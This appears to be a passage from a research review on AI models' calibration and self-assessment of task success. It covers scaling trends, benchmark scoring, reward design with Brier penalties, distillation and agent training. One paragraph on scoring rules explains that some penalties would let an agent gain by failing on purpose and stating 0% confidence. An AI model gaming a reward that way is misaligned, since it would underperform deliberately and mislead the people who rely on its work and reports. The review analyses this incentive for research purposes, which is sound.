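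Suppose the model and its teammate each get 60% of the questions right. If the model answers exactly the questions it would get right and passes the rest to its teammate, the team gets 84% right (60% plus 60% of the remaining 40%). If it passes questions on at random, the team stays at 60%.

Ackerman compared the models' choices with their results on the same questions in an earlier test. After adjusting for clues such as the topic and length of the question, the correlation between getting a question right and choosing to answer it never exceeded 0.3 for any model on any of the four question sets, where 1 would be perfect. Many of the correlations were too large to be due to chance, so the models used some knowledge of their own abilities. But surface clues often mattered as much, and nearly 30% of the clues that influenced the models did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models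 passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 led its team to a better score than either player would have got alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves. An earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that models answered too many or too few questions in much the same way when they had no teammate and could pass, so they probably weren't just misjudging the teammate.

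That report lists GPT-4.1 among the models that answered too often. Sonnet 3.5 therefore chose well and GPT-4.1 took on too much both there and in the contract experiment, although only one of the tests asked for percentages. Two models are too few to establish a general link, but the match makes it less likely that GPT-4.1's inflated percentages were only a matter of wording.

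## Whether larger and newer models judge themselves better

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that calibration improved as models grew. Researchers have since reported improvement, no change, and a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration". Much of the disagreement arises because they use "confidence" for different measurements: the probability a model assigns to an answer letter, a percentage it states, or how often its repeated answers agree. Some of it arises because certain scores improve whenever a model gets more answers right, even if it judges itself no better.

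### Choosing between lettered answers

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They showed each model questions with lettered options and read the probability it gave to each letter. On BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, calibration error fell with size and when the prompt included five solved examples. The largest model was well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, where many wrong options are common misconceptions.

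These models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants, and they weren't stating percentages. The format also mattered, because accuracy and calibration both got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". The largest model chose that option too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples didn't help. So a model could be good at comparing options and still be poor at noticing that none of them was right. An agent deciding whether it can do a job at all needs something closer to the second ability.

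Larger models were also better at judging their own answers. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right more often than a model's answers overall, and the difference grew with size. Larger models discriminated better even though their own answers were harder to judge, since smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to sort into right and wrong. But small models' Brier scores on programming exercises were misleadingly good, because nearly all of their programs failed and always predicting failure was enough to get a low (good) score.

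### Trends within three families

Barkan and colleagues asked models for their percentage chance of success before the attempt, which is closer to what an agent would need. They ranked the models in each family by average score on four capability tests. In the Claude family, the overconfidence gap on BigCodeBench shrank at every step up this ranking, and discrimination also seemed to improve. In the Llama and GPT families, neither measure showed a trend.

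The Claude family improved at judging its tasks, but it started from a low level, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

BigCodeBench was also one of the four capability tests in the ranking, so models near the top tend to solve more of these problems. That narrows the gap even if their forecasts stay the same. The AUROC doesn't depend on the success rate in this way, so the apparent rise in the Claude models' AUROC, though seen across only a handful of models, is better evidence of self-knowledge than their shrinking gap.

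On the longer SWE-bench Verified tasks, the models that fixed more bugs typically weren't better at telling their successes from their failures. Reasoning models had no advantage there either.

### Fifteen models on the same 200 questions

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared more recent models in *Confidence Bench*. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter test spatial reasoning, for example by asking where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations in which a small slip gives a plausible wrong answer. The rest ask for particular words from well-known books, or for facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

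Each model gave its answer and the probability that it was right in the same reply, so the test measures how well models judge their answers, not how well they predict success beforehand. The last column of the table shows how much each model's Brier score improves on that of a constant forecast, which always gives the model's overall accuracy as the probability. For Claude Opus 4.6, the constant forecast would score 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182, and the model scored 0.103, an improvement of 0.079.

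| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Improvement on a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.07 | 0.103 | 0.079 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.14 | 0.149 | 0.041 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.12 | 0.191 | 0.029 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.11 | 0.183 | 0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.17 | 0.251 | −0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.09 | 0.103 | 0.040 |
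| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.34 | 0.367 | −0.120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.20 | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 0.19 | 0.227 | 0.012 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 76% | 0.08 | 0.121 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 77% | 0.07 | 0.117 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 75% | 0.08 | 0.141 | 0.047 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72% | 0.09 | 0.131 | 0.070 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 71% | 0.08 | 0.133 | 0.075 |
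| One human volunteer | 71% | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.103 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the larger model of a generation has the better Brier score, but that newer models aren't always better. The last column gives a different picture. In the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, the larger model's advantage disappears after allowing for accuracy, and GPT-5 Nano improves on a constant forecast slightly more than standard GPT-5 does. (Nano failed to give a usable answer to 19% of the questions, and the researchers scored these as guesses with 25% confidence, which may have helped it.) The larger model keeps its lead in each Claude generation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stays far ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

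Newer models, however, did better than their direct predecessors in every case. Opus and Sonnet both improved twice in a row, and Gemini Pro improved from version 2.5 to 3.1. The researchers point to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as an exception, since it did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. But Flash-Lite is Google's cheaper line, and the test didn't include an earlier version of it, so its poor score may be due to its size rather than its release date.

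GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, even though its accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. High effort brought no further gain. This is modest evidence, because each setting had only three runs and scores varied by 0.006 to 0.016 between runs. The questions were also short, so a model can use the extra reasoning to check its answer before rating it, which it can't do for a bug that takes dozens of tool calls to fix.

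The best models were underconfident on the questions that nobody could be expected to know. They usually stated 25%, the chance of a random guess being right, but were right much more often. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories.

### How accuracy closes the gap

A model can become better calibrated without learning anything about itself. Suppose that a small model and a large one both state 90% confidence on every task:

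| Model | Tasks | Stated confidence | Success rate | Overconfidence gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Original | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 0.5 |
| Large | Original | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| Large | Harder | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 0.5 |

The large model is 35 points less overconfident on the original tasks only because it succeeds more often. Its confidence doesn't predict which tasks it will fail, with an AUROC no better than chance, and the 35-point improvement disappears on harder tasks.

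Small models behave much like this, as Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found with eleven models of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They answered school science questions from a collection called ARC-Challenge, and questions from TruthfulQA. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Calibration improved with size because accuracy rose towards a nearly fixed level of confidence. The Qwen2.5 family covers the widest range of sizes:

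| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 22% | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 billion | 67% | 0.21 | 0.49 | 43% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 3 billion | 75% | 0.23 | 0.55 | 59% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 7 billion | 88% | 0.04 | 0.58 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 14 billion | 92% | 0.02 | 0.66 | 79% | 0.13 | 0.63 |

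On the science questions, the largest model's calibration error (ECE) was about a twentieth of the smallest one's. Its AUROC was also higher, so it judged its own answers somewhat better, but at 0.66 its confidence was still a weak guide to which answers were wrong. A model can also have a low ECE and a poor AUROC. Gemma3-12B, from another family, got 89% of the science questions right and had an ECE of only 0.07, but its AUROC was 0.51, barely better than guessing. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy fell to 67% and its ECE rose to 0.26.

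Shen also worked out which models could answer some questions alone and pass the rest to a person, while getting at most 20% of their own answers wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test qualified. Qwen2.5-14B answered 99.8% of the science questions, so it qualified there because it was accurate, and almost no questions were screened out for low confidence. Screening by confidence did help on TruthfulQA, where the model answered 44% of the questions and got 14% of those wrong, compared with 21% over the whole test.

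The terminal-task forecasts that Suvarna and colleagues collected fit the same pattern. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2's average forecast was slightly higher than that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, so the gap between its forecast and its actual success rate was smaller only because it succeeded more often.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced the "Scaling Law of Miscalibration" in a study of distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a teacher. In this case, the teacher was a copy of the model that could also see extra information, such as the correct answer. After standard distillation, Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters stated an average confidence close to 100%. When the researchers changed the confidence that the models learned to imitate, their stated confidence followed their accuracy instead, so the constant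 level came from the training and not from model size.

These results don't show that miscalibration grows with scale, despite what the name suggests. If a model always states 100%, its overconfidence gap equals its failure rate, so the gap shrinks as the model improves. After one form of distillation, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on science questions rose from 90% to 97%, but its accuracy rose more, from 31% to 49%, so its gap fell from 59 points to 48. Zhang and colleagues do show that a model can become more capable without expressing more doubt. Almost all of the leading models they tested on science questions were also overconfident.

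A good calibration score on an old test may reveal little about how well a model judges itself on new problems. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) note in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* that leading models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release. If a model had improved that much while still stating 90% confidence on every question, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would have shrunk from more than 80 points to less than 30. Similarly, a probe trained on questions that a model nearly always gets right has few examples of failure to learn from, so it may be far too confident on harder ones.

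### Agreement between repeated answers

A model's size hardly affects how well it judges itself when confidence is measured by how often it gives the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers grouped the answers by meaning. They ran more than 650 such experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of up to 72 billion parameters.

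Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its answers also vary more, so its confidence is correspondingly lower.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how such models learn. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would improve the model's predictions of its training text, so training should already have made this correction. The argument does not require a large model, but it does require that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

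Models are expected to judge their confidence less well when they reason step by step, because they can't tell in advance where their reasoning will lead. In the experiments, text-prediction models became underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems. On school mathematics, their most common answer was nearly always right, but it often made up only a modest share of their 50 replies to a problem.

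Models with further training as assistants were often overconfident. Among these, the more accurate models tended to have smaller calibration errors, but mainly because they had less room to be overconfident. A model that is right 80% of the time can be overconfident by at most 20 percentage points on average, while one that is right 30% of the time can be overconfident by up to 70. Apart from this limit, the researchers saw little connection between accuracy and calibration.

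Kadavath and colleagues had also tested models that only predicted text, and did find an improvement with size. The lettered answer format may explain the difference. A small model might estimate roughly how likely an answer is but not be good at assigning that probability to the letter B. If so, part of the improvement found in 2022 came from larger models handling multiple-choice questions better.

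In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of measuring confidence on eleven models, most with between 7 and 123 billion parameters. Averaged over the methods, the usual scores improved only weakly with size. They point out that earlier studies often tested just one or two methods. The percentages that models stated hardly depended on the answer. Stated confidence differed between two answers with different meanings by only about 3 to 7 points more than it differed between two wordings of the same answer. The percentage seems to reflect the question more than the answer, which is a serious flaw when a model is reviewing answers but matters less when it makes a forecast before any answer exists.

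### Guessing instead of declining

Size and release date are also poor guides to whether a model will admit that it doesn't know something. The test *AA-Omniscience* measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, on the questions it didn't get right. It calls this share the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort and 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

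Models of similar strength can differ widely. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on the company's overall index of model ability. Fable 5.1 got 67% of the factual questions right, more than any other model on the test, and an estimated 24% wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it guessed on among those it couldn't answer correctly, was therefore about 73% (24 out of 33).

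The most accurate model wasn't the most cautious earlier in the year either. In Artificial Analysis's April standings, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. By September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It is unlikely to have the best self-knowledge. A low rate can reflect a general habit of declining to answer, since a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

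The hallucination rate can also go up when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 30 out of the 50 it didn't get right, or 60%. If its successor gets 70 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 10, it makes a third fewer errors, but its rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%.

Newer models have nevertheless made large gains on this test. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and the best net score was 4.8. By September 2026 the best was 44. Some of the gain came from models knowing more, but some models also guessed much less than their predecessors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence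 Index*. Comparisons over longer periods will need care, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a version of the test with 3,000 questions instead of the original 6,000.

GPT-6 Astra's improvement probably involved some ability to recognize questions it would get wrong. It declined more questions than its predecessor, but its accuracy was four points higher. Declining more questions at random would have lost some right answers, so the extra refusals seem to have fallen mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Astra may also have been able to answer more questions to begin with, which would have hidden some right answers lost to caution. Researchers could separate the two effects by making the model answer the questions it had declined and counting how many it got right.

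## How training raises or corrects overconfidence

Developers put most of their effort into making agents better at finishing tasks. Training for this could also make agents better at judging their own chances of success, but only if it rewards accurate judgements.

A model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant or an agent, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

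### What each reward teaches

Let *p* be an agent's true chance of completing a task and *s* the success estimate it states. The simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An attempt then earns *p* on average and declining earns nothing, so attempting is never the worse choice, even at odds of one in a hundred. The reward doesn't depend on *s*, so an agent that states 99% before every task earns as much as one that states its true odds. This reward therefore doesn't train the agent to give accurate estimates, though it doesn't directly teach overconfidence either.

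Developers can also reward the agent with some amount *t* for declining. Attempting a task is then better only when *p* is above *t*. If *t* is 0.3, the agent learns to separate tasks with a chance of success above 30% from the rest. This training still doesn't reward it for telling a 35% chance from a 95% chance, because it should attempt both tasks.

Varying the payment teaches more. Suppose that developers draw *t* at random between 0 and 1 for each task, and that the agent has to commit to an estimate *s* beforehand and attempt the task only if *s* is above *t*. Its average reward is

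*sp* + (1 − *s*²)/2 = ½ + *p*²/2 − (*s* − *p*)²/2

The first term on the left comes from attempts and the second from payments for declining. The right-hand side shows that the agent does best by setting *s* equal to *p*, and otherwise loses half the squared difference between them. That squared difference is the Brier penalty again, so the Brier score in effect tests an agent's choices at every possible cut-off.

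The direct method is to pay 1 for success and subtract the Brier penalty. A success earns 1 − (1 − *s*)² and a failure earns −*s*², so the average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *s*)²] − (1 − *p*)*s*² = *p*² − (*s* − *p*)²

The best estimate is again the true probability. An agent that states it earns *p*², which rises with *p*, so the agent still gains from improving its odds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove both results in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and train models with this reward.

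The table shows the average rewards for a task with a 30% chance of success, assuming that declining earns nothing unless it is explicitly rewarded.

| Behaviour | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0, and 0.5 for declining | 1 or 0, minus the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, states 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Attempts, states 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.27 |
| Declines | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Developers can't drop the reward for success and keep only the Brier penalty. An honest agent with probability *p* of success would then lose *p*(1 − *p*) on average, and could avoid the loss by failing on purpose and stating 0%. Some other proper scoring rules also favor deliberate failure, even when combined with a reward for success. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while deliberate failure earns zero. Damani and colleagues show that combining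 the reward and the penalty works only when the penalty is bounded.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a case where calibration error was a bad training target. Training a model only to reduce its expected calibration error (ECE) brought the error close to zero, but pushed the model towards random guessing, with 25% accuracy. Training it only to answer correctly gave 90% accuracy but poor calibration.

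### Exams with no credit for doubt

Most of the tests that developers compete on give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that says when it is unsure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, the original collection of software bugs behind several of the coding tests. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the researchers, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three tries.

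Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence cut-off, *t*, in a test's instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. A cut-off of 75%, for example, means a penalty of 3 points. When the cut-off is stated, a single model can do best at every level of strictness. If the penalty is secret, the best model depends on the marking, because lenient marking favours a model that answers more readily and strict marking favours one that abstains more often.

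This account of why models guess is incomplete, because a benchmark measures a finished model and doesn't train it. Benchmark scoring affects a model only if developers train on tasks with similar scoring, or use benchmark scores to choose between versions of the model. Both are likely, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much either contributes. Announcing a penalty is also not enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues told models the penalty for a wrong answer, the models almost never abstained, however large the penalty was. Models would probably need training on questions with such penalties.

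### What post-training did to calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contained a well-known early sign that post-training can damage calibration. In its charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning. Lost knowledge apparently wasn't the cause, since OpenAI found that the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in its exams.

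GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the charts don't show which part of post-training was responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues narrowed it down by comparing three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one also trained to imitate example conversations were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. The third version had gone through a further stage called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour whichever of two answers a judge preferred.

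Scoring rules can explain why preference training harms calibration more than predicting text or imitating conversations does. Those two methods use a proper scoring rule, which penalizes a model for giving an answer more probability than is warranted. Preference training rewards the model for widening the gap between the preferred answer and the other one, with no penalty for going too far. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* found an expected calibration error of 0.195 after direct preference optimization. Rescaling the model's probabilities reduced this to 0.113, and further training aimed at calibration reduced it to 0.024.

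All of these results concern the probabilities that a model gives to its answers. The percentages it states can be too high even before any post-training, so post-training can't be the only cause. Qwen2.5-7B, the pretrained model that Damani and colleagues started from, got 40% of one set of questions right and had an ECE of 0.53, which implies that it stated about 93% confidence on average.

### Paying for honest estimates

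Damani and colleagues compared the ordinary reward with the Brier reward on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. The model reasoned, answered, wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty and then gave its confidence. They also trained other copies of the model on mathematics.

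| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 56% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary reward | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 73% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary reward, confidence from a second model | 63% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 73% | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Brier reward | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 73% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

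Training with the ordinary reward lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model got more answers right. After training, it got 37% of the questions wrong, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50, which are the results of a model that states 100% confidence every time. On six other sets of questions, where its accuracy hardly changed, its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

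The Brier reward barely reduced the model's accuracy and made its confidence estimates somewhat informative. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.235 it would have got by always stating its average accuracy. In mathematics, a second model trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right did so better than the Brier-trained model did, so the Brier-trained model was using only part of the available evidence about which answers were wrong. It matched the second model, with an AUROC of 0.78, when the researchers first showed it 500 examples of how to analyse uncertainty.

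Training with a Brier-score reward improved calibration more than asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. The analysis reduced the ordinarily trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis, which also cut the amount of text it produced by more than half.

These estimates came after the answer, too late to help an agent decide whether to start. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to give one estimate before reasoning and another after answering. They compared the first estimate with the model's success rate over several attempts at the same question, and the second with whether that answer was right. On mathematics problems, their 7-billion-parameter model had about half the calibration error of the best method that used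 a single estimate, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best.

Single outcomes are noisier training targets for the first estimate than success rates, but they still teach the right forecast, because the Brier penalty averaged over them is smallest at the true success rate. The problem therefore seems milder than the mismatch Finlay and colleagues describe. Training the second estimate on a success rate would be a mistake, however, because the model would have to give the same number to right and wrong answers to a question.

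### Training an agent on its own failures

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, by Ashutosh Hathidara, adapts the Brier reward to agents, which have to predict whether a whole run will succeed rather than whether one answer is correct. At every step, the agent chooses an action and states the probability that the run will succeed. When the run ends, the reward compares the estimate from each step with the outcome.

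Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs in two text-based games, ALFWorld and TextWorld, and in WebShop, a text-based simulation of an online shop. Before training, the model's estimates of success were close to useless. Afterwards, their AUROC was 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in TextWorld and 0.85 in WebShop. Steps in the top tenth of estimates came from successful runs about 4.3 times as often as steps overall.

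An agent rewarded only for the task learned almost nothing about its odds of success. In WebShop, its AUROC rose from 0.50 before training to 0.56 after. This comparison is imperfect because the trained agent gave a readable estimate only 56% of the time, and Hathidara counted the missing ones as 50%, which pulls the AUROC towards chance. A later experiment mostly avoided this problem because the agent gave readable estimates from the start. Training it without the calibration reward still produced no clear improvement.

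Six ways of rewarding the estimates worked about equally well in WebShop, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88. One of them, the absolute difference between estimate and outcome, isn't a proper scoring rule. If *p* is the true chance of success and *s* is the stated estimate, the average penalty is *p* + *s*(1 − 2*p*), which an agent minimizes by stating 100% when the odds are better than even and 0% when they are worse. An agent trained this way can still rank its steps well, which is all AUROC measures, but the choice of rule matters when the estimates themselves need to be accurate.

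### How far along the run is

Some of the improvement on recorded runs may reflect timing instead of foresight, because failed runs usually last longer. Suppose an agent succeeds at one task in three steps and fails at another after six, and lowers its estimate by ten points at every step in both:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful run | 90% | 80% | 70% | | | |
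| Failed run | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

The agent's estimates are identical at each step that both runs reach, so they don't indicate which run will succeed. Yet comparing every step of the successful run with every step of the failed run gives an AUROC of 0.75.

Hathidara compared the trained agent's estimates with those of a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The predictor matched or beat the trained agent in ALFWorld and TextWorld, but not in WebShop. After Hathidara removed what these two clues could explain, the trained agent's AUROC was still 0.63 in ALFWorld, 0.68 in TextWorld and 0.81 in WebShop, while the untrained agent's was near 0.5 in all three. Training had therefore taught the agent more than these clues could explain, though less than the headline figures suggest.

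Further experiments trained the agent while it played ALFWorld, with six attempts at each game. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average estimated chance of success dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054. The four trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so the best was only slightly better than that constant forecast.

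Most of the remaining improvement came from the agent getting better at predicting which games it would fail. At the first step, before it had seen the result of any action, its AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. It got no better at telling winning attempts from losing ones at the same game. When all six attempts at a game fail, the reward pushes every estimate for that game down, so the agent learns that the game is hard. It can learn which attempts are going badly only if the six include both wins and losses. Hathidara selected training games with mixed results, but sometimes all six attempts still ended the same way.

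In TextWorld, the agent did get better at telling apart attempts at the same game over the first three steps, but not over whole runs. In ALFWorld, the training didn't reduce the agent's success rate, but it also didn't help the agent choose between games, since the untrained agent already ranked them well after a few steps. The trained agent mainly recognised hopeless games sooner.

### Copying a teacher that has seen the answer

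Training can also make a model overconfident by teaching it to imitate a better-informed teacher. In the distillation experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the teacher was a copy of the model with extra information, such as a worked solution. Suppose the model solves a certain problem three times in ten. The copy, given the solution, solves it nearly every time and reasonably states 99% confidence. The model learns to state 99% too, even though it won't have the solution when a user asks the question.

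The bias is toward overconfidence because developers choose extra information that helps. If a copy with that information succeeds more often than the model does without it, the confidence the copy demonstrates is too high for the model by the same margin, even if the copy is perfectly calibrated.

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a remedy that keeps the copy's reasoning and changes only the stated confidence. They have the model attempt each problem several times without help, then replace the stated confidence with the model's success rate before it learns from the example. The table shows the overconfidence gap in points, with and without this change, for one of the two distillation methods they tested.

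| Model | Task | Before distillation | Standard distillation | With measured success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Science questions | 59 | 48 | −12 |
| Qwen3-8B | Tool use | 32 | 32 | −1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Science questions | 49 | 43 | 8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Tool use | 37 | 31 | 17 |

The correction overshot in one case and left a sizeable gap in another. With the second distillation method, Olmo's gap on science questions fell only from 32 points to 23. Accuracy, calculated by subtracting each gap from the model's average confidence, was at most about half a point lower than with standard distillation in all eight comparisons.

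Zhang and colleagues argue that rewards like the Brier reward make models too cautious and less accurate. In their main results, Damani and colleagues report an accuracy loss of less than one point on the tasks they trained on, so the loss probably depends on the set-up. All of these methods also need an automatic way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, and enough attempts to learn from.

### Does competence bring calibration?

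These results show that developers can train for calibration, but they may not need to if agents learn to judge their odds simply by getting better at hard tasks.

Agents might learn to judge their chances of success as a by-product of training on long tasks, because dropping hopeless tasks early saves time. Suppose an agent has 100 hours, a full attempt takes ten, and half of its tasks are hopeless. If it can't tell which, it attempts ten tasks and finishes five. If it can recognise a hopeless task after an hour and drop it, the average task takes five and a half hours, so it gets through about 18 and finishes nine. Training that rewarded finished tasks per hour would strongly favour the second agent, even if neither agent was ever asked to state a probability.

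A general tendency to overestimate is also one of the easier faults to notice and correct. An agent that repeatedly expects to succeed but fails could count its failures and lower its estimates. One that never did this would keep wasting effort on bad approaches, making it a poor researcher or engineer. On this view, an AI capable enough to be dangerous would already have corrected its own overconfidence.

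The hours example assumes that the agent can spend the time it saves on other tasks. Damani and colleagues and Hathidara both used reinforcement learning with a fixed number of attempts per task, so an agent that gave up early on one task would gain no extra attempts at another. If the agent gets no reward for giving up and no penalty for carrying on, carrying on is always the better policy. Developers could change this by penalizing the agent for the time or computation it uses, which would give it a reason to learn when to give up.

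Persistence also often improves the chance of success. If each try at a problem has a 10% chance of working, an agent that stops after three tries succeeds 27% of the time, and one that makes 20 tries succeeds 88% of the time. An agent that wrongly expects each try to work behaves just like one that estimates the odds correctly and keeps trying because there is no penalty for failed tries. Both get the same reward, so training does not favor the accurate belief over the false one.

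The most successful people are often not the best calibrated, probably partly because of selection. If a thousand people start companies with a 2% chance of success, each believing the chance is 50%, about 20 will succeed, and all 20 will have been badly overconfident. Their success shows that a person, and perhaps an AI agent, can achieve a lot while misjudging the odds, but not that overconfidence helped, since the other 980 were just as overconfident. An agent could make up for poor calibration with other skills.

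The measurements so far don't support relying on accurate self-assessment to emerge as a by-product of other training. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested came from leading developers and could fix bugs in real software, yet they overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points even when reviewing the finished patch. Models also didn't reliably correct themselves when they had evidence of their earlier results. Over nine contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective about which ones it accepted, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

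Correcting a model's average confidence is easier than improving its predictions about individual jobs. When Fradkin and Krishnan gave models their own track records, the models' calibration improved but their profits didn't, because they still couldn't predict which jobs they would fail.

The argument from self-correction looks stronger for agents that keep learning while they work. An agent with a long memory of its own attempts, which most current models lack, could detect a pattern in its results. It would still have to treat its estimates as worth correcting. It would learn most on tasks with quick, clear results.

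Researchers could test whether calibration is a by-product of competence when time is scarce by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one with a separate time limit for each task and the other with a single time budget for all of them. If it is, the second copy should learn to abandon hopeless tasks and also state lower odds of success on them. If it instead abandons them promptly but still states a 95% chance of success, its decisions would reflect a better sense of its odds than its stated percentages do.

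## Whether calibration carries over to unfamiliar, one-shot plans

A model that has learned to judge its odds of success on one set of tasks can still judge them poorly on another. Researchers have tested this mostly with exam-style questions, and calibration gets worse as the new questions become less like the ones used in training. These experiments did not test plans that an agent can try only once, so any conclusion about such plans is an extrapolation.

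### New questions and new subjects

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained small predictors to estimate whether a model's answer will be right from its internal activity before it answers. Each predictor learned to copy the estimates of a second predictor, which read the model's activity after the answer. Across five open models, predictors trained on 500 examples had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.19 on new questions from the same collection, 0.27 on a different collection in the same subject, and 0.56 on a different subject, such as mathematics after training on factual recall.

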